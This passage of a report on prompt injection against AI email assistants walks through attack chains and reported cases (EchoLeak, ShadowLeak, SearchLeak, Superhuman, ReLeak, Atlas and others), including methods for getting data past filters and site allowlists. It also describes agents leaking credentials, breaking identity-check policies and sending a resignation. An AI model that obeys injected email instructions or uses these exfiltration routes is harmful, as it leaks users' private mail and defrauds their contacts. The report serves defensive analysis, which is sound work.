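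Suppose somebody at Borrum emails Brandt a routine question about delivery dates and adds an instruction for Brandt's assistant to include Aldine's latest prices in the reply. The attack only works if several conditions are met.

| Step | At Carrow Pumps | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieves the hostile message | It reads Borrum's email during a morning run | A spam filter; a trigger limited to certain senders |
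| The model accepts the instruction | It treats the request for Aldine's prices as part of its task | A detector that scans incoming mail; the model's own training |
| The assistant finds the private content | It searches the mailbox for Aldine's quotation | A search tool limited to the current conversation |
| The model fills in the recipient and the body | It addresses the reply to Borrum and adds the prices | Software that checks the address and scans the draft |
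| The software sends the message | The reply leaves Carrow's mail server | An approval step; no permission to send |

The assistant doesn't always need to search for private mail. If Brandt has asked for a summary of the week's quotations, Aldine's prices are already in the model's context, so limiting the search tool won't protect them.

Borrum could also choose where the assistant sends the prices. A direct reply to Borrum would look the most ordinary, because the assistant answers mail all day and Borrum has written to Brandt before. A rule that allows mail only to known correspondents would let it through, but the reply would reveal that Borrum had asked for the prices.

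A forward to a third address hides the attacker better than a reply and can include a whole email thread. But Brandt has probably never written to that address, and software can check for earlier messages to it without understanding the new one.

The private details can also go into a reply that the user requested. For example, Brandt might tell the assistant to confirm a delivery date to Borrum and get a draft that also mentions Aldine's price. The recipient and timing are what she expects, so she would have to read the draft closely to catch the addition, and someone who approves twenty drafts a morning may not do that.

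If Brandt later finds a copy in her sent folder, the attacker already has the content.

### What a reset link can open

A thief may care more about Brandt's password reset emails than about what people write to her. Anyone who knows her address can trigger one by clicking "Forgot password" on a shopping site. If the assistant forwards the reset link in time, the thief can choose a new password and log in.

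In *The 2FA Illusion*, Wang, Arora and Reiter tested how 50 major websites handled logins and resets in late 2024. At 49 of them, users could log in with a single factor, usually a password. Access to the account owner's email was enough to get in at 44 of those 49 sites (89.8%), mostly because the site would reset the password by email.

Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone, made a large difference. With it turned on, email access alone was enough at 6 of 33 sites (18.2%). Those six let users reset the password and receive the second-factor code by email. Wang and colleagues add that an intruder who controls the mailbox can delete the site's warning about the new password before the owner sees it.

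These figures apply only if the attacker can present a valid code or link. Tricking the assistant into forwarding an email gets the attacker one code or link at a time, and it has to arrive before it expires. An assistant that runs whenever mail comes in is therefore more useful to an attacker than one that runs once each morning.

### Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge

Between December 2024 and April 2025, Microsoft ran a public contest in which people tried to make a simulated email assistant send mail its user hadn't requested. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and its results.

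Each participant played a stranger who could send one email per attempt. The simulated user then made a fixed request, search software picked out some emails, and a language model answered. The model had a tool for sending mail. Participants couldn't see the model's answer or the tool's exact name, but the contest website showed them which stages their email had passed.

The contest had four levels:

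- Level 1: the user asked for a summary of the two latest emails, one of which was the hostile one.
- Level 2: the user asked for a summary of the ten latest, with the hostile email in the middle.
- Level 3: the user asked about a project, and the model saw the hostile email only if it ranked among the ten most relevant.
- Level 4: the user asked about a budget, and the attacker also had to get a profit forecast copied out of another email.

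Only Level 4 involved stealing anything. At the other levels, the assistant just had to send the word "confirmation" to a given address. Success there shows that a stranger could make the assistant send mail, which is necessary but not sufficient for theft.

The organisers tested four defences. Spotlighting marks the emails as data and tells the model not to obey them. Prompt Shield is a classifier trained to recognise injections. LLM Judge uses a language model to decide whether an email is an attack. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activations before and after it reads the mail to detect whether its task has changed. A fifth setting combined all four. With four levels, five settings and two models (Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini), attackers faced 40 combinations.

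A second phase used only the first two levels, with better defences and a list that blocked known attacks from the first phase.

In all, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. These contained 208,095 different emails, because participants often tried the same email against several combinations. A submission succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defence missed it, and the model called the sending tool with the right address and text. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, which reanalysed the data in September 2026, gives the share of submissions that passed each stage.

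| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| Assistant retrieved the email | 97.74% | 99.88% |
| Defence did not detect it | 50.62% | 48.50% |
| Model called the sending tool | 11.11% | 6.31% |
| Full success | 0.814% | 0.337% |

The tool-call row includes emails that a defence had detected, because the organisers recorded what the model did with those too.

Across both phases, the defences caught 49.66% of submissions after retrieval. Another 46.80% got past the defences, but the model didn't call the tool. In under 1%, the model called the tool undetected, but the attack failed because the address or text was wrong. The 46.80% figure makes the models look more resistant than they were, since some participants sent harmless emails just to see how the defences reacted.

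Evading the defences partly conflicted with persuading the model. In Phase 1, the model called the tool for about 19% of the emails that a defence detected, but only 4% of those the defences missed. The model wrote exactly the message the attacker wanted about 24,400 times, and the defences caught about 21,400 of these. Without the defences, the success rate would have been roughly eight times as high.

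### What a rate below one per cent means

The 0.8% success rate is per attempt, and attackers can try again. Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted how many of the teams that tried a combination eventually beat it. These are the results for Level 4, the theft of the profit forecast, with GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
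| LLM Judge | 31.8% |
| All combined | 16.6% |

Successful teams made 89 submissions before first beating Prompt Shield and 506 before first beating LLM Judge, averaged over the four levels, although the numbers varied widely between teams. One winning team had a language model rewrite an email that had already succeeded, and one in every 10 to 15 versions worked.

Brandt would probably notice 500 strange emails from one supplier, but an attacker could test them on a private copy of the same assistant and send her only the one that worked.

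Combining defences helped a lot. In Phase 2, nobody beat the full set of defences protecting the GPT model, though that phase didn't include the theft level. The organisers set the detectors to flag fewer than 5% of harmless test emails. Even a 2% rate would mean two false alarms a day in a mailbox that receives 100 messages daily.

Many of the successful emails looked like normal correspondence, and some contained no command. One participant got past a defence on Phi-3 by submitting the contest website's description of the task. Genuine emails often contain requests to send, confirm or forward things, so a filter can't block every message that contains one.

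The September reanalysis recommends checking the tool call as well as the incoming email. Its classifiers, trained on Phase 1 and tested on Phase 2, were very poor at predicting which undetected emails would trigger a tool call (an F1 of 0.05) and much better at predicting whether a tool call would have the attacker's address (0.94). These scores exaggerate the difference, because F1 tends to be higher for common outcomes. About 84% of the tool calls in Phase 1 had the attacker's address, so a classifier that always predicted it would have scored about 0.91 on that phase. The recommendation still makes sense, because software can compare an address with Brandt's contacts without interpreting the email.

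### Newer models

The contest can show only so much about current assistants, because both of its models date from 2024. Phi-3 didn't support tool calls at the time, so the organisers had to improvise them. The ranking of the defences and the trade-off between evading a filter and persuading a model will probably hold for longer than the percentages.

Newer models may not always do better, though. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of these newer models had a higher rate than the 2024 models in Microsoft's contest.

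The two contests aren't directly comparable. Participants in the later one could see the conversation and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger, which made their task easier, but in most scenarios they also had to keep the model's final answer from revealing the attack. The later contest also covered coding and web tasks as well as email. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

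### Six thousand emails to one assistant

In early 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval ran a challenge with a setup closer to a real mailbox. He published the email address of Fiu, an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 with access to a file of secrets, and offered a prize to anyone who could get it to reveal them.

In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) reports that 1,600 senders sent the agent about 4,000 emails in three days. They posed as administrators, invented emergencies and compliance audits, and wrote in several languages. None of them got the secrets. Willison (2026) reports that by June about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, all without success.

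Fiu's only special protection was a system prompt of about fifteen lines, which told it never to reveal the file and never to run commands or send data out because of an email. The challenge's page, hackmyclaw (2026), explains that Fiu was also told not to reply without human approval, but that nothing in the software enforced this.

This is good evidence that a strong model with clear instructions can resist a large number of amateur attacks. Several things made Fiu's job easier than that of Brandt's assistant:

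- The secret was one named file that Fiu never needed to share. Brandt's assistant has to quote prices and dates in some replies and withhold them from others, so no short rule can cover everything private in her mailbox.
- Fiu worked out what was going on. Around the 500th email, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It also began to skip messages as probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times.
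- Most senders tried once or a few times. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 messages with the assistant would be more dangerous, but Fiu didn't reply to every email.

Even if all 6,000 attempts had been independent and equally good, a true success rate of one in 2,000 would produce no successes about 5% of the time. Willison sees the result as a sign that the makers' training is working, but he still advises against using an assistant where an injection could cause irreversible damage. That advice applies to assistants that could send private mail to a stranger, since this can't be undone.

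### Who the request seems to come from

Fiu's attackers were strangers, but Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*, tested hostile emails that appear to come from a colleague. They built simulated workplaces with dozens of files, an inbox and a few named co-workers, and let an agent work there for more than 40 conversation turns before it encountered the attack. The attack arrived by email in 40 of their 120 cases.

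On the OpenClaw agent framework, the email attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60.0% against Kimi K2.5, 67.5% against DeepSeek V3 and 75.0% against GPT-5.1. The success rate also depended on the framework, rising to 62.5% for Sonnet on Nanobot.

These rates are far higher than those in the public contests, partly because the researchers kept redesigning their emails until they worked. The cases also include harms other than theft, such as altered files and payment details. A theft counted as soon as the private data appeared in something the agent wrote, such as a draft email, even though an approval step might still have stopped the draft from going out.

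While refining the attacks, mostly against Sonnet 4.6, Wei and colleagues noticed that success depended heavily on the apparent sender. Requests from a team lead or direct manager worked best. Requests from senior executives worked less well, because the agent seemed to judge whether that person would plausibly make that request. In one case, the agent disclosed confidential codes in response to an email from the treasurer, who was responsible for the payment, while a broader request from the chief financial officer failed. The agent treated automated messages with suspicion and rejected requests from unknown addresses however the researchers worded them.

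Attackers succeeded far more often when they asked the agent to add a detail to a report it was already writing than when they asked it to do something new, such as forwarding a file to a personal address. Sonnet never forwarded credentials in these tests, whereas GPT-5.1 did so in at least 60% of the cases where attackers tried to make it.

The researchers don't give success rates for each type of sender, so these findings are more observations from building the test than measurements. They did run one controlled comparison, using eight theft cases with five planted secrets each. Sonnet leaked all 40 secrets when the workplace files identified colleagues by name, and 19 when the researchers replaced the names with job titles. They conclude that the agent trusts a sender partly because the sender's name matches one in the files.

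### An outside address that worked

Other assistants may not reject unknown addresses. In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), researchers at the security company Varonis emailed an OpenClaw agent from an outside Gmail account, posing as its team lead, "Dan". They claimed there was an emergency and asked for access to a test system. The agent searched the mailbox, found cloud access keys, database passwords and server logins, and sent them to the Gmail address.

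A second email casually asked for the week's customer export to use in a presentation. The agent sent a list of 247 business customers with contact details, contract dates and revenue. Both attacks worked even when the agent's instructions required it to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests. Afterwards, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it had broken this policy.

Varonis ran the agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and found both models susceptible to this kind of deception. Model differences may explain the contrast with Sonnet, but the agents' instructions and mailbox contents also differed. Varonis doesn't say how many times it tried each email, so the test shows that the attack can succeed but not how often.

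Varonis calls this "agent phishing" and distinguishes it from prompt injection, because the email contains an ordinary request with nothing hidden. The effect is the same, but the distinction helps in choosing defences. An injection scanner would probably have missed a request for a spreadsheet, but checking the sender's real address would have exposed "Dan".

### When the colleague's account is real

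A criminal who takes over a colleague's mailbox doesn't need to fake an address. If the mailbox belongs to Brandt's manager, the criminal can read the old mail, learn that Brandt's assistant is preparing a comparison of gasket suppliers, and ask the assistant to include each supplier's current price and discount.

This request has nearly all the features that worked in the ClawSafety tests. It comes from a direct manager whose name the assistant knows, and it adds a detail to a task already in progress. The reply goes to an address that Brandt writes to every week, so refusing to send mail to strangers would not stop it. The message also passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC, as mail from any stolen account would.

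Nobody seems to have tested this exact attack with a real compromised account. ClawSafety simulated trusted senders by placing emails in the inbox, which is fairly close because an assistant sees much the same thing in both cases.

An approval step would show Brandt a draft to her manager containing prices the manager is allowed to see, so she would probably approve it. The criminal can then read the reply in the manager's mailbox and delete it there, leaving a copy in Brandt's sent folder that looks like ordinary office mail. Calling the manager would expose the fraud, but few people call their manager to confirm a request for a price list. An administrator might notice an unfamiliar sign-in to the manager's account, but nothing in Brandt's mailbox would prompt anyone to check.

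## Getting private mail out through links, images and web requests

If Helen Brandt's assistant can't send mail, it can't reply to Borrum with Aldine's prices, but the prices can still leave her mailbox inside a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log every address visitors request. An attacker who gets private text into an address on their own site can read that text in the log once something requests the address.

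### How a web address carries private text

Suppose Brandt asks her assistant to summarise the week's quotations. One of the emails comes from Borrum and contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant ends its summary with an image at this invented address:

`https://pictures.example/logo.png?note=aldine-4.20-per-seal`

Everything before the question mark identifies a file on a server. Websites use the part after it for details such as search terms, and here the assistant has put Aldine's price there. When Brandt's browser tries to load the picture, it sends the full address to the server, where Borrum can read it. The picture doesn't have to exist. Brandt might see a broken-image symbol, or nothing if the server returns a single pixel.

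The assistant needs no special tool to leak mail this way, because it only has to write a line of text and the browser makes the web request. Language models usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, which the chat window displays as a formatted page.

An image is one of several things that can trigger the request:

- **Image:** the browser loads it as soon as the answer appears.
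- **Link:** the owner has to click it.
- **Form:** some online forms accept answers written into the address, so requesting the address submits the form.
- **The assistant's own browsing:** the assistant opens the address itself, as if it were doing research.
- **Link preview:** apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a linked page to show a preview. The security company PromptArmor points out that this makes the same kind of request as a click, as soon as the assistant posts its answer.

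The security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023 that attackers could use URLs to steal data, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Microsoft restricted image loading in Bing Chat that May. OpenAI added a partial defence in December, and Rehberger later found ways around it. He has counted dozens of similar flaws in AI products since then.

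### When a permitted site passes the data on

Microsoft's 2023 fix used a Content Security Policy, a web page's list of the sites from which the browser may load images and other material. If pictures.example isn't on the list, the browser won't load the image, so Aldine's price isn't sent to that site.

A list of permitted sites fails if one of them stores what it receives where the attacker can read it. Willison has collected several examples. Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent could connect only to certain sites, including Anthropic's own service for developers. PromptArmor showed that an injected instruction could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service. The default list for Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, included a site built to record incoming requests for whoever set up the page.

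A permitted site can also relay the data. Some services fetch any address they receive, for example to preview a page or analyse a picture. The browser sends the permitted service a request containing the attacker's address, and the service contacts the attacker. The browser checks only the first request against its list of permitted sites. Redirects from trusted sites cause a similar problem.

Lists also go out of date. Salesforce's list still contained a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received customers' email addresses from a Salesforce AI agent.

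A company usually puts a site on its list of allowed sites because it trusts whoever runs the site. To prevent leaks, it would also need to know who can read what the site receives and whether any of the site's services fetch other addresses. That is much harder to find out for a domain as large as Google's or Microsoft's.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data without the user clicking anything. They called the attack EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, give a peer-reviewed account based on public information, but they did not reproduce the attack. Some details below therefore come from the discoverers' report, Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

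The attacker could email an employee but had no access to the company's Copilot. Copilot could read the employee's mail and files, though it couldn't send email. For the attack to work, the employee only had to ask Copilot a question during normal work.

Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions before they reached the model. Aim's email, which was worded as a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI, got past the classifier.

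Copilot searches for material related to each question, so it would read the hostile email only if the email turned up in the results. Aim wrote a long email that repeated its instructions under headings about many workplace topics, such as staff onboarding and leave. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various subjects, although Ravia gives no success rate.

The email told the reader to put the most sensitive information available in a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" because an outsider's message made the model use unrelated internal data.

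**Getting past the link filter.** Copilot removed external links written in the usual Markdown form from its answers. Markdown also lets a writer put the address on a separate line, like a footnote, and the filter missed links written that way. The employee would still have had to click the link, so Aim used the same form for an image, which the browser loads automatically.

The browser loaded images only from a list of permitted sites, which did not include the attacker's. Aim first found a relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. Aim then found a preview service in Microsoft Teams that was on the list and fetched any address it received, so it passed the data to the attacker without requiring the employee to accept an invitation.

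Copilot normally cites the material behind an answer. To hide the source, the attacker included an instruction in the email not to cite it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed the instruction. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved from mail, files and Teams conversations, but not everything the employee could open. If Brandt had asked about holiday rules, Aldine's quotation would probably have been safe unless she had discussed it earlier in the chat.

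The automatic leak was possible only because the classifier, the link filter and the list of permitted sites all failed. But the link and image protections had the same gap, so having both added little.

Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft started fixing it that spring and finished in May 2025, working on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw was made public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it, and Ravia writes that the company confirmed no customers were affected. Neither account explains how Microsoft checked. Stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's Teams service, so the company could probably check more easily than its customers could.

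Reddy and Gujral also rate eight possible defences against each stage. These ratings are theoretical, although one sentence in the paper refers to "our tests".

### ShadowLeak: requests from OpenAI's servers

EchoLeak relied on the employee's browser to start the request, whereas in Radware's *ShadowLeak*, OpenAI's servers made it. ShadowLeak targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that can access both Gmail and the web and spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report.

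Radware, a security company, sent an email that looked like a follow-up about a restructuring. Hidden instructions in the email told the agent to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and look them up on what appeared to be a staff compliance site. When the user asked for a report on that day's mail, the agent opened the site with the employee's details in the URL.

This took Radware several attempts. The agent refused plain requests to send the data, and in some later versions it opened the site without including the details. The attack became reliable when the email told the agent to encode the details first, supposedly to protect them. The model complied, and the software that made the web request received only a harmless-looking string. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran.

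A company's own security tools can't detect this kind of leak, because the request never passes through the company's network. Radware also found no comparable limit on the sites the agent could contact, so the attacker didn't need a relay. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

### Shortwave: a link the user has to click

In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Heinzelmann and Port report testing the email client Shortwave for the security firm ERNW in 2025. Shortwave didn't display images in its assistant's answers, so attackers couldn't use EchoLeak's automatic method of getting data out.

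The researchers made the assistant search for an email from Google's account service and put the email's text inside a link that looked like a discount offer. The text left the mailbox only if the user clicked the link. The researchers could also start the attack through Shortwave's ready-made "Find urgent emails" request, so the user didn't have to open the hostile message or ask about it.

The researchers also found that attackers could get private mail out through the assistant's own web browsing. This required an optional feature that was off by default, and the user had to confirm each request unless they had turned confirmation off. The researchers thought many users would enable the feature and skip the confirmations, but they had no figures on this.

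Shortwave responded by showing a warning and the full address when a user clicks a link. It also began showing users exactly what the assistant saves to memory. When Heinzelmann and Port published in September, they had not retested the browsing feature, which Shortwave had moved to its paid plans. At that point the company was still considering their suggestions for the feature.

### Superhuman: a permitted form

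Superhuman, another email client, displayed images only from a list of permitted domains. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* shows how an attacker could get around this restriction because the list included the domain that hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and read the responses.

The user asked for a summary of recent mail. In one unopened email, the attacker had told the assistant that the user needed a way to give feedback on the results. The assistant produced an image whose address was a link for submitting a form, with the contents of other emails filled in as the answer. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form to the attacker.

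In one test, a single answer from the assistant leaked the full text of several emails, including financial, legal and medical information. In another, a single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. PromptArmor hid the instruction in white text but says the attack would also have worked with visible text, since the user never had to open the email containing it.

The assistant's web search could open any address, which gave attackers a second way to get mail out. Removing Google Forms from the list would still have left the mailbox exposed. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on the first working day after PromptArmor's report and deployed further patches until 11 January 2026, the day before publication.

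### SearchLeak: no hostile email

The attack in Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) began with a link to Microsoft's real website. Copilot's search page accepted a query in its address, and Copilot treated that query as instructions, so an attacker could write instructions into a link and send it through email, Teams or any other channel. One click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found in the address of an image.

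Microsoft's safeguard turned dangerous formatting into plain text only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. The request went to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which was on the list of permitted sites. Bing's image search then opened the attacker's web address to analyse the supposed picture.

An injection scanner that checks incoming mail could miss this attack, since the instructions don't need to arrive by email. A link filter is unlikely to block a genuine Microsoft address. The victim has to click the link, but the attacker can choose what Copilot looks for instead of depending on what the victim asks. Even a subject line may be valuable, because some contain login codes.

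Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) rates the flaw as critical, says Microsoft has fully mitigated it and reports no exploitation.

### Manus: an email that ran code

An email can also lead an agent to run a program. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how security researchers at Salt Labs tested the Manus agent, connected to Gmail, in 2026. Manus recognised their first hidden instruction as malicious and warned the user. The researchers then disguised a small piece of code with an unusual encoding. Manus decoded the text, ran the code on its server, and warned only afterwards.

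The code was harmless, and the published account doesn't describe any mail being stolen. But it shows that checking an answer's wording or links may not be enough, because a running program can make its own web requests if the server allows them. Salt Labs reported the problem through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the technique no longer works.

| Case | Entry | User action | Data reachable | Way out | Fix | Evidence of real use |
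|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Ask Copilot a question | Mail, files and chats in Copilot's context | Image, relayed by Teams | Microsoft's servers, May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| ShadowLeak, 2025 | Email | Request a report on recent mail | The inbox; potentially other connected services | Agent's browsing, from OpenAI's servers | August 2025 | None reported |
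| Shortwave, 2025 | Email | Request a summary, then click a link | Mail the assistant could search | Clicked link; also the assistant's browsing | Link warning; browsing not retested | None reported |
| Superhuman, reported December 2025 | Email | Request a summary | Mail the assistant could search | Image that submitted a Google form; also web search | December 2025 to January 2026 | None reported |
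| SearchLeak, 2026 | Link to Microsoft's site | Click it | Mail, calendar and files open to the victim | Image, relayed by Bing | By 4 June 2026 | None, according to Microsoft |
| Manus, 2026 | Email | Have Manus process mail | Not shown | Code on the server; no theft shown | Fixed | None reported |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a victim of these attacks would have no unexpected message in the sent folder. In ShadowLeak, only OpenAI could have searched its servers for earlier attacks, and Radware doesn't mention whether OpenAI did. The hidden instructions in the October 2026 phishing campaign that Infosecurity Magazine described were meant to promote the email itself, not to steal mail.

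### The case that the repairs work

Vendors blocked most of these methods before the public learned of them, and the researchers knew of no victims. Superhuman acted within days. Several attacks also needed more than one flaw to work, so a vendor could stop them by fixing one of the flaws, even if the model still followed the instructions in the email.

The routes by which private mail can leave are easier to control than a model's judgement, because ordinary software can enforce a rule about web requests every time. Willison argues that removing these routes is generally the easiest way to break the lethal trifecta.

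Some fixes have also become broader. OpenAI's January 2026 post describes a rule that applies to every site, reputable or not. ChatGPT automatically opens an address only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. The crawler wouldn't have found an address containing Aldine's price, so ChatGPT would look for another source or show Brandt a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the warning can show her the information that would be sent out. Rehberger calls the new defence a significant improvement, though not a complete solution.

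The models may be improving too. Nobody extracted the secret from Fiu, the assistant that received 6,000 hostile emails. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, writes that obvious attacks at the start of a batch had made Fiu more likely to treat later emails as attacks. He then changed the setup so that Fiu processed each email separately, and the secret still didn't leak. He is now less worried about prompt injection, although he expects weaker models to do worse.

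### The case that the weakness recurs

OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak worked for less than two months. It stopped ChatGPT from adding text to a web address, but Radware's *ZombieAgent* got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT then opened the addresses in the order that spelled out the private text. Radware reported the new attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

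A similar trick worked against Claude in 2026. Claude could open addresses that came from the user or a web search, and links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site that got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following such links letter by letter. Anthropic blocked that route as well. OpenAI's newer rule makes the method harder but doesn't eliminate it, because the choice of which public pages to open can still reveal a little information.

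When one vendor fixes a flaw, other vendors may not check their own products for it. Three months after Superhuman's last patch, PromptArmor found that OpenAI's Codex agent would also submit private emails to an attacker's Google Form, in almost the same way. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* reports that OpenAI has fixed this.

Microsoft's record is the most worrying. Ravia's 2025 report printed Copilot's list of permitted sites, which included Bing, and SearchLeak used Bing as a relay in 2026. On 3 December 2026, EchoLeak's discoverers, now at Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that one of them again sent data out through an image and Bing. Microsoft's injection detector also failed again.

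The other two ReLeak attacks used features that EchoLeak didn't use. In one, Copilot created a document containing a web address with private data in it, and Microsoft's background systems requested that address. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, this could happen even after the chat had ended. In the other, Copilot ran code that contacted the attacker directly, although Microsoft stated in its documentation that its code sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

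Researchers built the ReLeak attacks, and Cato knew of no affected customers, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign". The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November.

New features can also let attackers steal data through a permission that seems harmless. Willison describes how Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Such an email could include an image loaded from an outside server, and opening the message could send an attacker a download link for the user's files.

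### How far to trust a fix

The individual fixes seem to work. None of these reports shows an old attack working again unchanged, and attackers now have to do more work than they did in 2023. The steady stream of new cases may also make the problem look worse than it is, because researchers who fail to find a way to get mail out seldom publish.

For someone choosing an assistant, though, the recurring weakness is the better guide to future leaks. After this fix, as after earlier ones, the model can still obey instructions in a stranger's email, and each new feature that fetches a web address gives it another possible way to send private mail out. Cato's researchers found ReLeak by using AI agents to write and test hostile prompts, a method that vendors can use before release and attackers can use afterwards.

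A broad rule like OpenAI's deserves more confidence than a patch for one kind of link, but only where the product applies it. Rehberger found that OpenAI's earlier defence was missing from its Mac and iPhone apps, so a question that was safe to ask the assistant elsewhere could leak mail in those apps.

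## Sending harmful mail in the owner's name

An attacker who can make Helen Brandt's assistant send mail can profit from a message that appears to be hers, because other people believe what she writes. The attacker may have no interest in what her mailbox contains.

Such a message really comes from her account. When the assistant sends mail through a tool call, Carrow's mail service treats the message like one that Brandt typed. It leaves from the same server, signed with the same DKIM key, so it passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Those checks can't show whether Brandt or her software wrote the text.

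The owner's history with the recipient helps the attacker too. A filter that flags first-time senders won't flag her on that basis, because she has emailed the recipient for years, and some recipients may have her on an allowlist. The assistant can also reply in an existing thread, where the other person expects to hear from her.

A criminal who steals Brandt's password gets the same advantages and can also read the replies. An attacker working through the assistant usually can't, which makes it hard to run a fraud that takes several messages. The attacker can get around this by including a link, phone number or bank account for the recipient to use. Unlike the criminal with the password, this attacker leaves no unfamiliar sign-in for Carrow's administrators to find.

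### Defrauding the owner's contacts

A criminal who wants Carrow's money may have more success writing to the accounts department as Brandt than trying to fool Brandt herself, because accounts pays suppliers at her request. If the assistant tells accounts in her name that Aldine has a new bank account, Brandt has no chance to notice that the message is odd.

The attacker could also make the assistant write to all the owner's contacts. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this on the mailbox of an employee of Enron, the energy company whose emails became public after its collapse. Their agent could search the mailbox, list the contacts and send mail. They planted one hostile email at a time and asked the agent ten ordinary work questions, five times each. With their most effective method, the agent sent a phishing link to every contact in 98% of runs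 with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4o-mini.

Both models date from 2024, so current assistants may do better. A mass mailing is easy to notice because some contacts will ask Brandt about it, but one false message to the accounts department could go unnoticed until Aldine complains that it hasn't been paid.

### Resigning on the owner's behalf

Some messages do harm just by being sent. Borrum might try to make the assistant accept Borrum's quotation, or make it tell Aldine that Carrow has chosen another supplier. A polite rejection would work better than deleting Aldine's quotation, because it gives Aldine a reason not to call.

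OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack the company found against the agent in its Atlas web browser. The agent can click and type on websites as its user would. A hostile email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked for a draft of an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

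OpenAI found this injection using a language model it had trained to attack the agent. The model learned from its successes and failures through reinforcement learning. Before settling on an injection, it could test a draft in a simulator, get back a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise the draft and try again. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find new attacks before they do.

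OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent's model against the attacks it had found, released the new version to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around the model. OpenAI gives no success rate for the resignation attack before or after the update, so the case shows only that the attack was possible.

The post also advises users to give agents specific tasks and to check confirmation requests carefully. The user in the example had given a specific task, and the attack still worked. OpenAI writes that its agents are designed to ask before sending an email, but doesn't mention in its written account of this case whether the agent asked.

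OpenAI later built a stronger automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used it to help train its production models. In an August 2026 update, injections hidden in emails, web pages and other outside material still succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. That figure is an average over OpenAI's test environments and doesn't measure the chance of a real breach.

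### Email that copies itself

The attacker may also want Brandt's assistant to pass the injection on. A computer worm is malicious software that spreads from one machine to another on its own. In an email worm of this kind, the part that spreads is text, and the assistants do the copying. (Anthropic's researchers have used "AI worm" for something else, a small AI model that copies itself between household devices, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports.)

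The text spreads only if three conditions hold:

- **An assistant retrieves the hostile message.** This happens automatically if the assistant reads all new mail. An assistant that searches for relevant messages may never find it.
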